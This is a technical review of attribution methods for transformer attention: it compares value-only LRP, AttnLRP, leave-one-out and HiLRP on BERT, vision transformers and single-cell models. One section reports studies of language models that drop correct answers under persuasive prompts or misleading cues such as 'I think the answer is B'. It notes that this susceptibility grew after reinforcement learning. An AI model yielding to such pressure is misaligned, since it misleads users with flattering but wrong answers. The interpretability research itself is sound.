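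The translation models show a milder version of this. On a test of whether the verb agrees with its subject, accuracy fell from 87.5% with learned attention to 85.8% with fixed self-attention, and You, Sun and Iyyer found that the gap grew with the distance between subject and verb. Fixed local weights do the most damage where the model needs information from distant words, and such cases are rare enough that the average BLEU score barely changes.

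Two models can also perform equally well but use attention differently. In *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026) trained one-layer models on an artificial next-token task. Each sequence contained informative tokens, which identified the right answer, and common tokens, which didn't. All the models reached a training loss close to zero, but some concentrated their attention on the informative tokens while others often predicted correctly with little attention on them.

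To find out why, Vashisht and Ramaswamy fixed the share of attention on the informative tokens and trained only the value side. When the value and output matrices were separate, as in an ordinary transformer, the loss fell nearly to zero at a share of 0.2. When they merged them into one matrix, the loss fell more slowly at that share, which left more to gain from sharper attention. As a simplified example, a weight of 0.2 on a value of 20 contributes as much as a weight of 0.8 on a value of 5. Replacing one model's attention weights with the other's could therefore make its predictions much worse, even though both models originally make the same predictions.

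### Heads that choose which token to copy

Some heads are easier to analyze because they mainly select a token, and the selection largely determines the output. Elhage and colleagues describe induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence. If a text contains "Mary Sue" and later "Mary", an induction head at the second "Mary" attends to "Sue" and copies it. It can find "Sue" because an earlier head has added to the vector at "Sue" the information that the preceding token was "Mary". The query carries "Mary", the key carries "comes after Mary", and the value carries "Sue".

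One can test this account by patching in either the key or the value from a second prompt at the position of "Sue". An ideal induction head would respond as follows.

| First name in the second prompt | Key patched | Value patched |
|---|---|---|
| Anna Sue | Attention leaves "Sue" | Head still copies "Sue" |
| Mary Ann | Attention stays at the same position | Head copies "Ann" |

A comparison with "Anna Sue" would suggest that the head works by routing, and a comparison with "Mary Ann" that it works through values. Both results are right, because the first concerns why the head attended to that position and the second concerns what information it received from there. The two effects are harder to separate with real token vectors, since the value at "Sue" may also contain some information about the preceding name.

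In indirect object identification, a pair of prompts can isolate the effect of the query. Changing the second "Bob" in "Alice met Bob, and Bob handed the keys to" to "Alice" changes the right answer from "Alice" to "Bob". The first two names come before the change, so their keys and values are the same in both prompts. A head that copies one of these two names can switch to the other only if its query changes.

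Wang and colleagues tested how the suppression heads affect the name-copying heads' queries. They used path patching, which replaces an earlier head's output only where it enters one chosen part of a later head, and took the replacement outputs from prompts with three different names. The patch affected which name the name-copying heads attended to, even though the name tokens' values did not change.

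A value-only explanation misses this, as an invented example shows. Suppose a name-copying head gives 0.8 of its attention to "Alice" and 0.1 to the first "Bob". The value of "Alice" raises the model's preference for "Alice" over "Bob" by 5, and the value of "Bob" lowers it by 5. The head then adds $0.8 \times 5 - 0.1 \times 5 = 3.5$ to the preference. If a patched query divides the attention equally between the two names, the head adds 0. The values haven't changed, so the whole loss of 3.5 comes from routing. The value-only rule would split the original 3.5 into +4 from "Alice" and −0.5 from the first "Bob", and would attribute nothing to the second "Bob", which influenced the query.

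### Swapping attention patterns in language models

Two recent studies apply this kind of test to language models that give up a correct answer under pressure. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) examines a few "decision heads" that strongly influence which answer option the model chooses. The researchers analyzed what these heads write to the output, which indicated that the heads copy whichever option they attend to rather than work out the answer themselves. They then ran the model on a persuasive prompt but gave the decision heads the attention patterns from a run without the persuasion, leaving the value vectors unchanged. They conclude that rerouted attention is a major mechanism of persuasion.

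*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) uses the same prompts to compare two stages of training. The prompts are multiple-choice questions with a cue towards a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B." The cue's effect is how much it raises the probability of that option. In Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, two openly released models, the effect grew by about 0.075 between a checkpoint trained on preferred and rejected answers and the final checkpoint after reinforcement learning.

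To find out whether attention caused the difference, the researchers recorded the attention patterns of both checkpoints in six middle layers. They ran each checkpoint with the other's patterns, keeping its own weights for everything else. They also swapped the queries, keys and values separately. The table shows what fraction of the difference each swap removed, first for patterns moved from the earlier checkpoint to the later one and then for the reverse.

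| Swapped in six layers | Tulu-3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention patterns | 0.72, 0.73 | 0.61, 0.62 |
| Queries only | 0.50, 0.46 | 0.57, 0.54 |
| Keys only | 0.45, 0.35 | 0.22, 0.24 |
| Values only | 0.38, 0.33 | 0.21, 0.28 |

Attention patterns accounted for more of the difference than values did, and queries for more than keys. Gupta and colleagues note that these shares needn't add up. Swapping queries and keys together is the same as swapping the patterns. In Tulu, this joint swap has an effect of about 0.73, while the separate effects of queries and keys add up to more than 0.8. The interaction reduces the sum of the separate effects here, whereas in the running example it completely reversed the two separate effects.

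Swapping attention patterns across six layers also changes more than the routing, because new patterns in one layer alter the vectors that enter the next, and so alter its values. The identity separates the two paths exactly only within a single head.

The models answered all the uncued questions correctly both before and after the swap. A test of accuracy on ordinary questions would therefore have shown no effect from the new attention patterns, even though they changed how strongly the models responded to a cue.

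The controls support the result, with some reservations. Gupta and colleagues had required that swapping the six middle layers remove more than twice as much of the difference as swapping any control set. The control sets excluded those six layers and the layers whose heads read the cued letter. Tulu failed this test because two random sets removed 0.63 to 0.74 of the difference. Both sets contained layer 17, which has a head that passes the cue's effect on to the answer, and swapping that layer alone removed 0.68 and 0.64. The researchers then drew 20 new random sets for each model, leaving out all the layers already implicated, and every set moved the difference by less than 0.3. However, they had identified layer 17's role using the same questions, and the comparison used only 57 questions for Tulu and 54 for OLMo.

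The effect also depends on where the change is made. In Tulu, scaling attention to the cue only in the heads that read the cued letter changed those heads' attention as intended but did not bring the two checkpoints' behavior closer together. Scaling it in the six layers below removed almost all of the difference (0.97 and 0.99). An attribution that covers only the heads with the most striking attention patterns could therefore miss the routing responsible for the behavior.

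Reducing attention to a cue weakens its effect whether the cue is correct or misleading. In Gemma-2-2b, multiplying attention to the cue by 0.1 in every layer removed 75% of the wrong answers that misleading cues had added and 76% of the accuracy that correct cues had added.

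## Comparing the attention rules on the same models

Several studies have applied the value-only rule and AttnLRP's attention rules to the same trained models, and which does better depends on the measure. On BERT, the value-only rule agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP does for short film reviews, and about equally well for long ones. AttnLRP has done better on most perturbation tests. On one vision transformer it also localizes objects better, though it conserves far less relevance. The choice between the two often affects the results less than other parts of the method do, such as the treatment of normalization.

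### The 2024 comparison

Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP when they introduced AttnLRP in 2024. They tested both methods on LLaMA 2, Mixtral 8x7b, Flan-T5 and vision transformers, and scored them with perturbation curves. AttnLRP scored higher, which supported their objection to stopping relevance at the softmax.

Perturbation curves depend only on how a method ranks the tokens. Suppose the leave-one-out scores of four tokens are 10, 1, 0.5 and 0, and a method gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1. Both sets of scores produce identical curves, but their correlation is only 0.83, because the method understates how much the first token stands out. The 2024 result therefore left open whether AttnLRP's scores also had the right sizes.

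### Agreement with leave-one-out on BERT

You et al. tested this on two versions of BERT-base, a 12-layer encoder, one fine-tuned on SST (the short movie reviews) and the other on IMDB. For each review, they computed the correlation between the leave-one-out scores and each method's scores, then averaged the correlations over the reviews.

This is the cleanest available comparison. When You and colleagues switched AttnLRP to the value-only rule in all 12 layers, they got exactly their CP-LRP results, so the two methods differ only in how they treat attention.

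The table also shows their perturbation results for both orders of removal and the gap between them, where larger is better.

| Data and method | Correlation with leave-one-out | Least relevant first | Most relevant first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| SST, CP-LRP | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| SST, leave-one-out | 1 | 1.11 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| IMDB, AttnLRP | 0.25 | 3.72 | −2.64 | 6.36 |
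| IMDB, CP-LRP | 0.26 | 3.73 | −3.02 | 6.75 |
| IMDB, leave-one-out | 1 | 2.20 | −0.94 | 3.14 |

On SST, the correlation with leave-one-out is more than twice as high for CP-LRP, the value-only rule, as for AttnLRP, but AttnLRP has a slightly better gap. On IMDB, the correlations are practically equal and CP-LRP has the better gap. You et al. write that CP-LRP lags behind AttnLRP on perturbation measures, but in their results it does so only on SST, in the test that removes the most relevant tokens first.

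Ranking tokens by leave-one-out gives a slightly smaller gap than either LRP method on SST, and less than half of theirs on IMDB. If leave-one-out were the right answer, it should give the largest gap, so this result is a reason for caution about both measures. The cause is probably redundancy. A long review usually contains other words that support the same verdict, so the effect of removing one word is a poor guide to the effect of removing many.

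On IMDB there is another mismatch, because You and colleagues removed tokens in blocks of 16 to save computation but still calculated the correlations token by token. They suggest that longer texts contain more correlated features, which would explain why the correlation improves so little. If so, a correlation of 0.25 may reflect the limits of leave-one-out as much as those of the attributions.

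One step in the calculation could also have put AttnLRP at a disadvantage. You et al. normalize every map to sum to 1 before computing the correlation, which reverses the correlation's sign if the map's original total is negative and otherwise leaves it unchanged. CP-LRP's scores add up to roughly the logit, whereas AttnLRP's total can have the opposite sign if the covariance of logits and values is negative enough. They don't report how often this happened, so it may not have mattered.

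### Which layers account for the difference

You et al. also changed the rule in only some layers, going one layer at a time, forward from the first layer and backward from the last. The table shows some of the results.

| Layers with the value-only rule | SST correlation | SST gap | IMDB correlation | IMDB gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| 1–6 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 6.37 |
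| 1–9 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 6.41 |
| 11–12 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 6.67 |
| 10–12 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.21 | 6.72 |
| 7–12 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 6.73 |
| 2–12 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 6.76 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, most of the benefit comes from the middle and later layers. Changing layers 7 to 12 raises the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly more than changing all 12 does, while changing layers 1 to 6 raises it only to 0.29. The best single layer to change is the tenth, which raises the correlation to 0.32. Changing the last layer alone has no effect.

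On IMDB, the best rule for a layer depends on the measure even within one model, although You and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent across both measures. Using the value-only rule in the last two layers lowers the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20. The correlation is highest, at 0.30, with the value-only rule in the first seven, eight or nine layers and AttnLRP's rules in the rest. But nearly all of the increase in the gap comes from the last three layers, where the value-only rule lowers the correlation.

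The gap on SST is also unstable in the ablation. It is 0.98 with the value-only rule in layers 2 to 12 and falls to 0.79 when the rule is extended to the first layer. But switching only the first layer of AttnLRP to the value-only rule raises the gap from 0.83 to 0.87. Because changing one layer can move the gap by 0.19, the difference of 0.04 between AttnLRP and CP-LRP can't support a conclusion. The correlations on SST are much steadier, rising almost without interruption as the value-only rule is extended from either end of the model.

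### Routing or halving?

You et al. conclude that AttnLRP's softmax rule is a major source of error. Their experiment can't quite establish this, because switching to the value-only rule both removes the relevance that goes through the queries and keys and doubles the relevance that goes through the values.

The doubling matters because relevance in the residual stream isn't halved. Suppose two words each add 1 to the output, but the first word's content passes through one attention layer and the second's through three. Leaving routing aside, AttnLRP gives the first word 0.5 and the second 0.125. The value-only rule gives each word 1, which is also how much the output falls when either word is removed. This halving would therefore lower AttnLRP's correlation with leave-one-out even if its softmax rule were perfect.

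A third version of the method could separate the two effects. It would halve the relevance of the values, as AttnLRP does, but send nothing into the attention weights. With the `half` function from the gradient form of AttnLRP, this takes one line:

```
O = half(A.detach() @ V)
```

In the running example, the values would receive 1.5 and 0, and the query and keys would receive nothing. If this version correlated with leave-one-out as poorly as AttnLRP, the halving would explain AttnLRP's poor result. If it did as well as CP-LRP, the cause would be the routing relevance. You et al. didn't include such a control.

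Their explanation makes the control more important. They report that attention is flatter in several middle and later layers, and argue that the softmax derivative provides little signal when the logits are large but similar. However, a weak signal would only make the routing relevance small, so AttnLRP's scores would be close to those of the halved version and the softmax rule would do little harm. The softmax rule itself could account for the drop from 0.52 to 0.22 only if the routing relevance were large and wrong.

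### Why leave-one-out doesn't favor the routing term

Masking a token removes its value from the weighted sum and also redistributes its attention over the remaining tokens. The formulas for a single head show why a reference based on masking need not favor AttnLRP, even though the value-only rule ignores this redistribution.

For a head with one query and one output number, the leave-one-out score of source token $i$ is $A_i(V_i - O)/(1 - A_i)$. If the token's attention weight is small, this is close to

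$$A_iV_i - A_iO.$$

The value-only score is the first term. It misses the second term, which is minor if the head's output is small compared with the values of the tokens that matter. AttnLRP gives the same token, through its value and its key together,

$$\tfrac12 A_iV_i + \tfrac14 Z_i\,A_i(V_i - O).$$

The factor $A_i(V_i - O)$ correctly accounts for competition, but AttnLRP multiplies it by the logit, so the correction has the wrong sign when the logit is negative.

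For example, a head with three source tokens, attention weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and values of 4, 0 and −2 has an output of 1.5. Logits of $\ln 2$, 0 and 0 produce these weights, and subtracting 5 from each logit leaves the weights unchanged.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Correlation with leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 2.5 | −0.5 | −1.17 | 1 |
| Value-only rule | 2 | 0 | −0.5 | 1.00 |
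| AttnLRP, original logits | 1.22 | 0 | −0.25 | 1.00 |
| AttnLRP, logits lowered by 5 | −0.35 | 0.47 | 0.84 | −0.99 |

The value-only rule's scores are slightly wrong in size but still correlate almost perfectly with leave-one-out. AttnLRP does equally well with the original logits, but adding the offset reverses its scores without changing the head's behavior. If the routing term varies this way from head to head, it could lower the correlation more than omitting it would.

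Whether this happens in BERT is untested. An offset would reach the token scores if it came from a component that all the token vectors share, but not if it came from a bias in the key layer. A simple test would be to measure the average logit in each layer and check whether it predicts where the value-only rule helps.

### Relevance retained

In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) extend LRP to vision transformers that reduce an image's resolution in stages or replace the usual attention with variants that need less compute. To choose an attention rule, they compared the value-only rule with AttnLRP's softmax rule in an ablation on 200 images. The value-only rule retained 0.82 of the relevance and the softmax rule 0.29. On ViT-B, the softmax rule localized objects better but more than doubled the conservation error. They made the value-only rule their default because it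 conserves relevance better, and they call the softmax rule a "contrast-enhanced heuristic" that doesn't decompose the logit.

The rules retain different amounts of relevance largely because of how they are defined. The value-only rule conserves relevance in an attention head by design, whereas AttnLRP assigns about a third of it to a constant in the running example, and half in a saturated head. Over several layers, AttnLRP can be expected to lose much of the relevance, whether or not it divides the rest correctly among the tokens.

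Achtibat and colleagues would also dispute the accounting, since they treat the constant as an extra unit and count its share as conserved. The 0.29 therefore fairly describes how much relevance reaches the input, but it isn't evidence about which image patches the model used. A reader who wants scores that add up to the logit has good reason to prefer the value-only rule.

In HiLRP's own results, conservation has little to do with the other measures. The pointing score in the next table is the share of images in which the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object.

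| Model | Relevance retained by HiLRP | Pointing score |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.13 | 0.96 |

The method retains six times as much relevance on Swin-B as on EfficientViT-B1, but it points at the object equally often on both models. Nishankar and colleagues say the relevance lost at the pixels comes from the rule they use for convolutions and for the layer that turns image patches into vectors. They claim exact conservation only for the token-level operations their proofs cover.

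### Localization

In the HiLRP study, the softmax rule won only on localization. Nishankar and colleagues suspect that double counting inflated its score. ViT-B classifies an image from a special class token, and they say the softmax rule counts the attention from that token twice. A patch that the class token attends to would get credit for its content and again for being attended to. This makes the map look better when the class token attends mostly to the object.

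The explanation is plausible, but counting both effects isn't necessarily an error. A patch can affect the prediction through both its content and the attention it draws, and an attribution that includes routing should give credit for both. An experiment that hides patches from the class token could show whether the extra credit is justified. The pointing score can't show this, because it compares the map with an outline of the object, not with the model's behavior. If a model recognizes a boat by the water around it, its map should highlight the water, but the pointing score would penalize it for doing so.

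The main benchmark in the same study compares complete methods on ten networks, and the ranking of AttnLRP and HiLRP reverses between the two plain vision transformers. On ViT-B, AttnLRP has a pointing score of 0.78 and HiLRP has 0.70. On DeiT-B, a similar network trained differently, AttnLRP has 0.84 and HiLRP has 0.90. The benchmark used 100 images per model, so AttnLRP leads by eight images on ViT-B and HiLRP by six on DeiT-B. The two methods also use different rules outside attention, so neither difference can be attributed to the attention rule.

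Objects in the test images are mostly large and central, which makes the task easy. Nishankar and colleagues included a control that ignores the image and places a fixed blob of relevance in the middle. It had the highest average precision of any method in the benchmark. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), a second benchmark from an overlapping team, found a similar problem with bounding boxes. Methods based on class activation maps, which weight a network's late feature maps by their gradients, scored highest with boxes on most of the models. Pixel-level outlines of the objects showed that this advantage came largely from saturation of the measure.

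*Playing the Network Backward* provides further evidence that localization and faithfulness can move in opposite directions. Its method holds the attention weights fixed, but several other settings can vary, including a temperature that controls how strongly relevance concentrates on the largest contributions. The researchers tested it on ViT-B/16 with 565 images. In the table, higher localization is better, and so is a lower pixel-flipping score, which measures the output as the most relevant pixels are removed.

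| Method | Attention weights | Localization | Pixel flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | Constant | 0.509 | 6.97 |
| Settings chosen for localization | Constant | 0.711 | 7.48 |
| AttnLRP | Receive relevance | 0.644 | 6.43 |

The first two rows both use the value-only rule, but their localization scores differ by 0.202, and the maps that localize better do worse at pixel flipping. AttnLRP falls between them on localization and has the best pixel-flipping score of the three. Whether the value-only rule localizes better or worse than AttnLRP therefore depends on the settings. The researchers tuned each method separately, which is fair to the methods, but it means the table doesn't isolate the effect of the attention rule.

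That paper separately tests the value-only rule against the ordinary gradient. This test does isolate attention, but it doesn't cover AttnLRP, which halves the gradient at each product.

### Measures that can't separate the methods

Some measures give nearly the same result for every method, so a tie on one of them doesn't show that the rules are equivalent. Faithfulness Correlation hides random parts of an image and checks whether the change in the output matches the total score of the hidden parts. Across the 118 combinations of model and method in the HiLRP study, its average stayed between −0.072 and 0.085, while the typical spread from image to image was 0.23. Methods that found the object did no better on this measure than methods that missed it.

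Nishankar and colleagues explain that modern vision transformers are so robust to missing patches that hiding an important region hardly changes the logit. If so, the problem affects any test that hides only a small part of an image, including leave-one-out for single patches. A token's leave-one-out score can be near zero because the token is unimportant or because other tokens make up for its absence, as with redundant words in a long review.

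They recommend comparing attributions with Shapley values for image segments, which they estimate by adding the segments in random order. This would test the attention rules well because Shapley values account for redundancy and treat competition for attention as part of the model's behavior. HiLRP's rank correlation with the Shapley values was 0.53 on both Swin-T and PVT-v2 and 0.42 on EfficientViT-B2. But the main comparison on this measure is with Grad-CAM and gradient methods, not the softmax rule, and it used only 50 images, so it could detect only large differences.

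### Models of single cells

The most direct evidence from outside text and images comes from *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues, 2026), which studied transformers that read the activity of genes in a single cell. Some are language models that an earlier project, Cell2Sentence, adapted to read a cell as a list of gene names, ordered from most to least active. Another, scGPT, combines each gene's name with its measured activity. The researchers froze the models, trained a linear classifier on top to recognize the cell type, and attributed the classifier's output to the genes.

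Before using LRP for their main analysis, they scored several attribution methods for faithfulness. Higher scores are better, and scores are comparable only within a row.

| Model | LRP, value-only rule | LRP, AttnLRP's rule | Gradient × Input | Integrated Gradients | Attention rollout | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell2Sentence, Pythia-410M | 1.198 | 1.283 | −0.600 | 1.160 | 0.017 | 0.013 |
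| Cell2Sentence, Gemma2-2B | 1.085 | 0.945 | −0.121 | 0.068 | −0.002 | 0.005 |
| scGPT, blood | 4.948 | 5.140 | 0.268 | −1.576 | 0.885 | −0.008 |

AttnLRP's rule is ahead by 7% on Pythia-410M and by 4% on scGPT, but the value-only rule is ahead by 15% on Gemma2-2B, so neither is consistently better. Without error bars, it is unclear whether any of these differences would appear again if the experiments were repeated. The researchers report that their attributions for a related task, predicting how a cell responds to a change in one gene, were robust to the choice of LRP rules.

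Both versions of LRP perform much better than Gradient × Input, which does worse than random scores on the two language models. On Pythia-410M, the value-only rule beats Gradient × Input by 1.798, while the two attention rules differ by 0.085. If both versions of LRP treat the normalization as fixed, as CP-LRP and AttnLRP do, most of the improvement over Gradient × Input probably comes from what they have in common.

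The two rules could score similarly over a whole set of cells and still rank genes differently within the same cell. For this study, which looks for known marker genes near the top of each ranking, the choice of rule still seems to make little difference.

### Differences outside attention

In the 2022 ablation, the LayerNorm rule contributed much more than the attention rule. In LibraGrad's ablation, freezing the attention weights could help or hurt, depending on how the method treated normalization. HiLRP gives an example in which the outcome depends entirely on normalization.

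Nishankar and colleagues applied AttnLRP to five transformers that work at several resolutions, using ordinary gradients wherever AttnLRP had no rule. The relevance fell to zero on four of them and grew to 3.08 times the logit on Swin-B. HiLRP, which uses the value-only rule, retained between 0.13 and 0.77 of the logit on the same models. This doesn't show that the value-only rule is better than the softmax rule. The relevance collapsed because the normalization layers had no rule of their own, and the Gradient × Input scores of such a layer add up to almost zero. It would have collapsed in the same way with the value-only rule.

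Even a single missed layer can do this. Nishankar and colleagues warn that a popular library of vision models defines special versions of its normalization layers, which can bypass a correction applied to the standard version. The program runs without an error, and the map can look reasonable. AttnLRP's maps on EfficientViT-B2 summed to zero but still had a pointing score of 0.93. HiLRP therefore stops the calculation if it finds a normalization layer without a rule.

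A published difference between two attention rules could come from a normalization layer that one implementation handled and the other missed. You et al. avoided this by changing the rule within a single implementation and checking that the two ends of their layer ablation matched AttnLRP and CP-LRP. Comparisons that take each method from its own library do not rule this out. The gains of position-aware LRP over AttnLRP also call for caution, because they came partly from summing only positive scores across layers.

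### Models without a clean comparison

The comparison with leave-one-out covers only one architecture, BERT-base, and one task, deciding whether a film review is positive. You et al. list this as a limitation. Nobody has published the same layer-by-layer comparison for a language model that generates text, and there are reasons to expect different results.

Attention sinks are one of them. The value-only rule gives a sink a score near zero if its value vector is short. But masking the sink redistributes attention at every later position, so its leave-one-out score could be large enough to dominate the correlation for the whole text. AttnLRP might do better because it can give the sink relevance through its keys. If the heads are saturated, though, AttnLRP would assign the keys almost no relevance, and both rules would miss the effect of masking the sink.

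Lookup tasks would also be a harder test of the value-only rule than film reviews. In a review, words such as "dull" carry the evidence themselves, so a rule that follows content will identify them. In a question about which city John is in, the name "John" determines where the model attends but isn't the answer. The 2024 perturbation tests included generative models (LLaMA 2 and Mixtral), but a perturbation curve combines the effects of words that carry evidence and words that direct attention, so it can't show which kind a method ranks correctly.

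The comparisons are also limited in model size. The largest model in any of them is Mixtral 8x7b, released in 2023, and the largest in the single-cell study has about 2 billion parameters. For vision, the ablation that isolates the attention rule measures how much relevance each rule retains and how well it localizes, but doesn't show which rule better predicts the effect of removing a patch.
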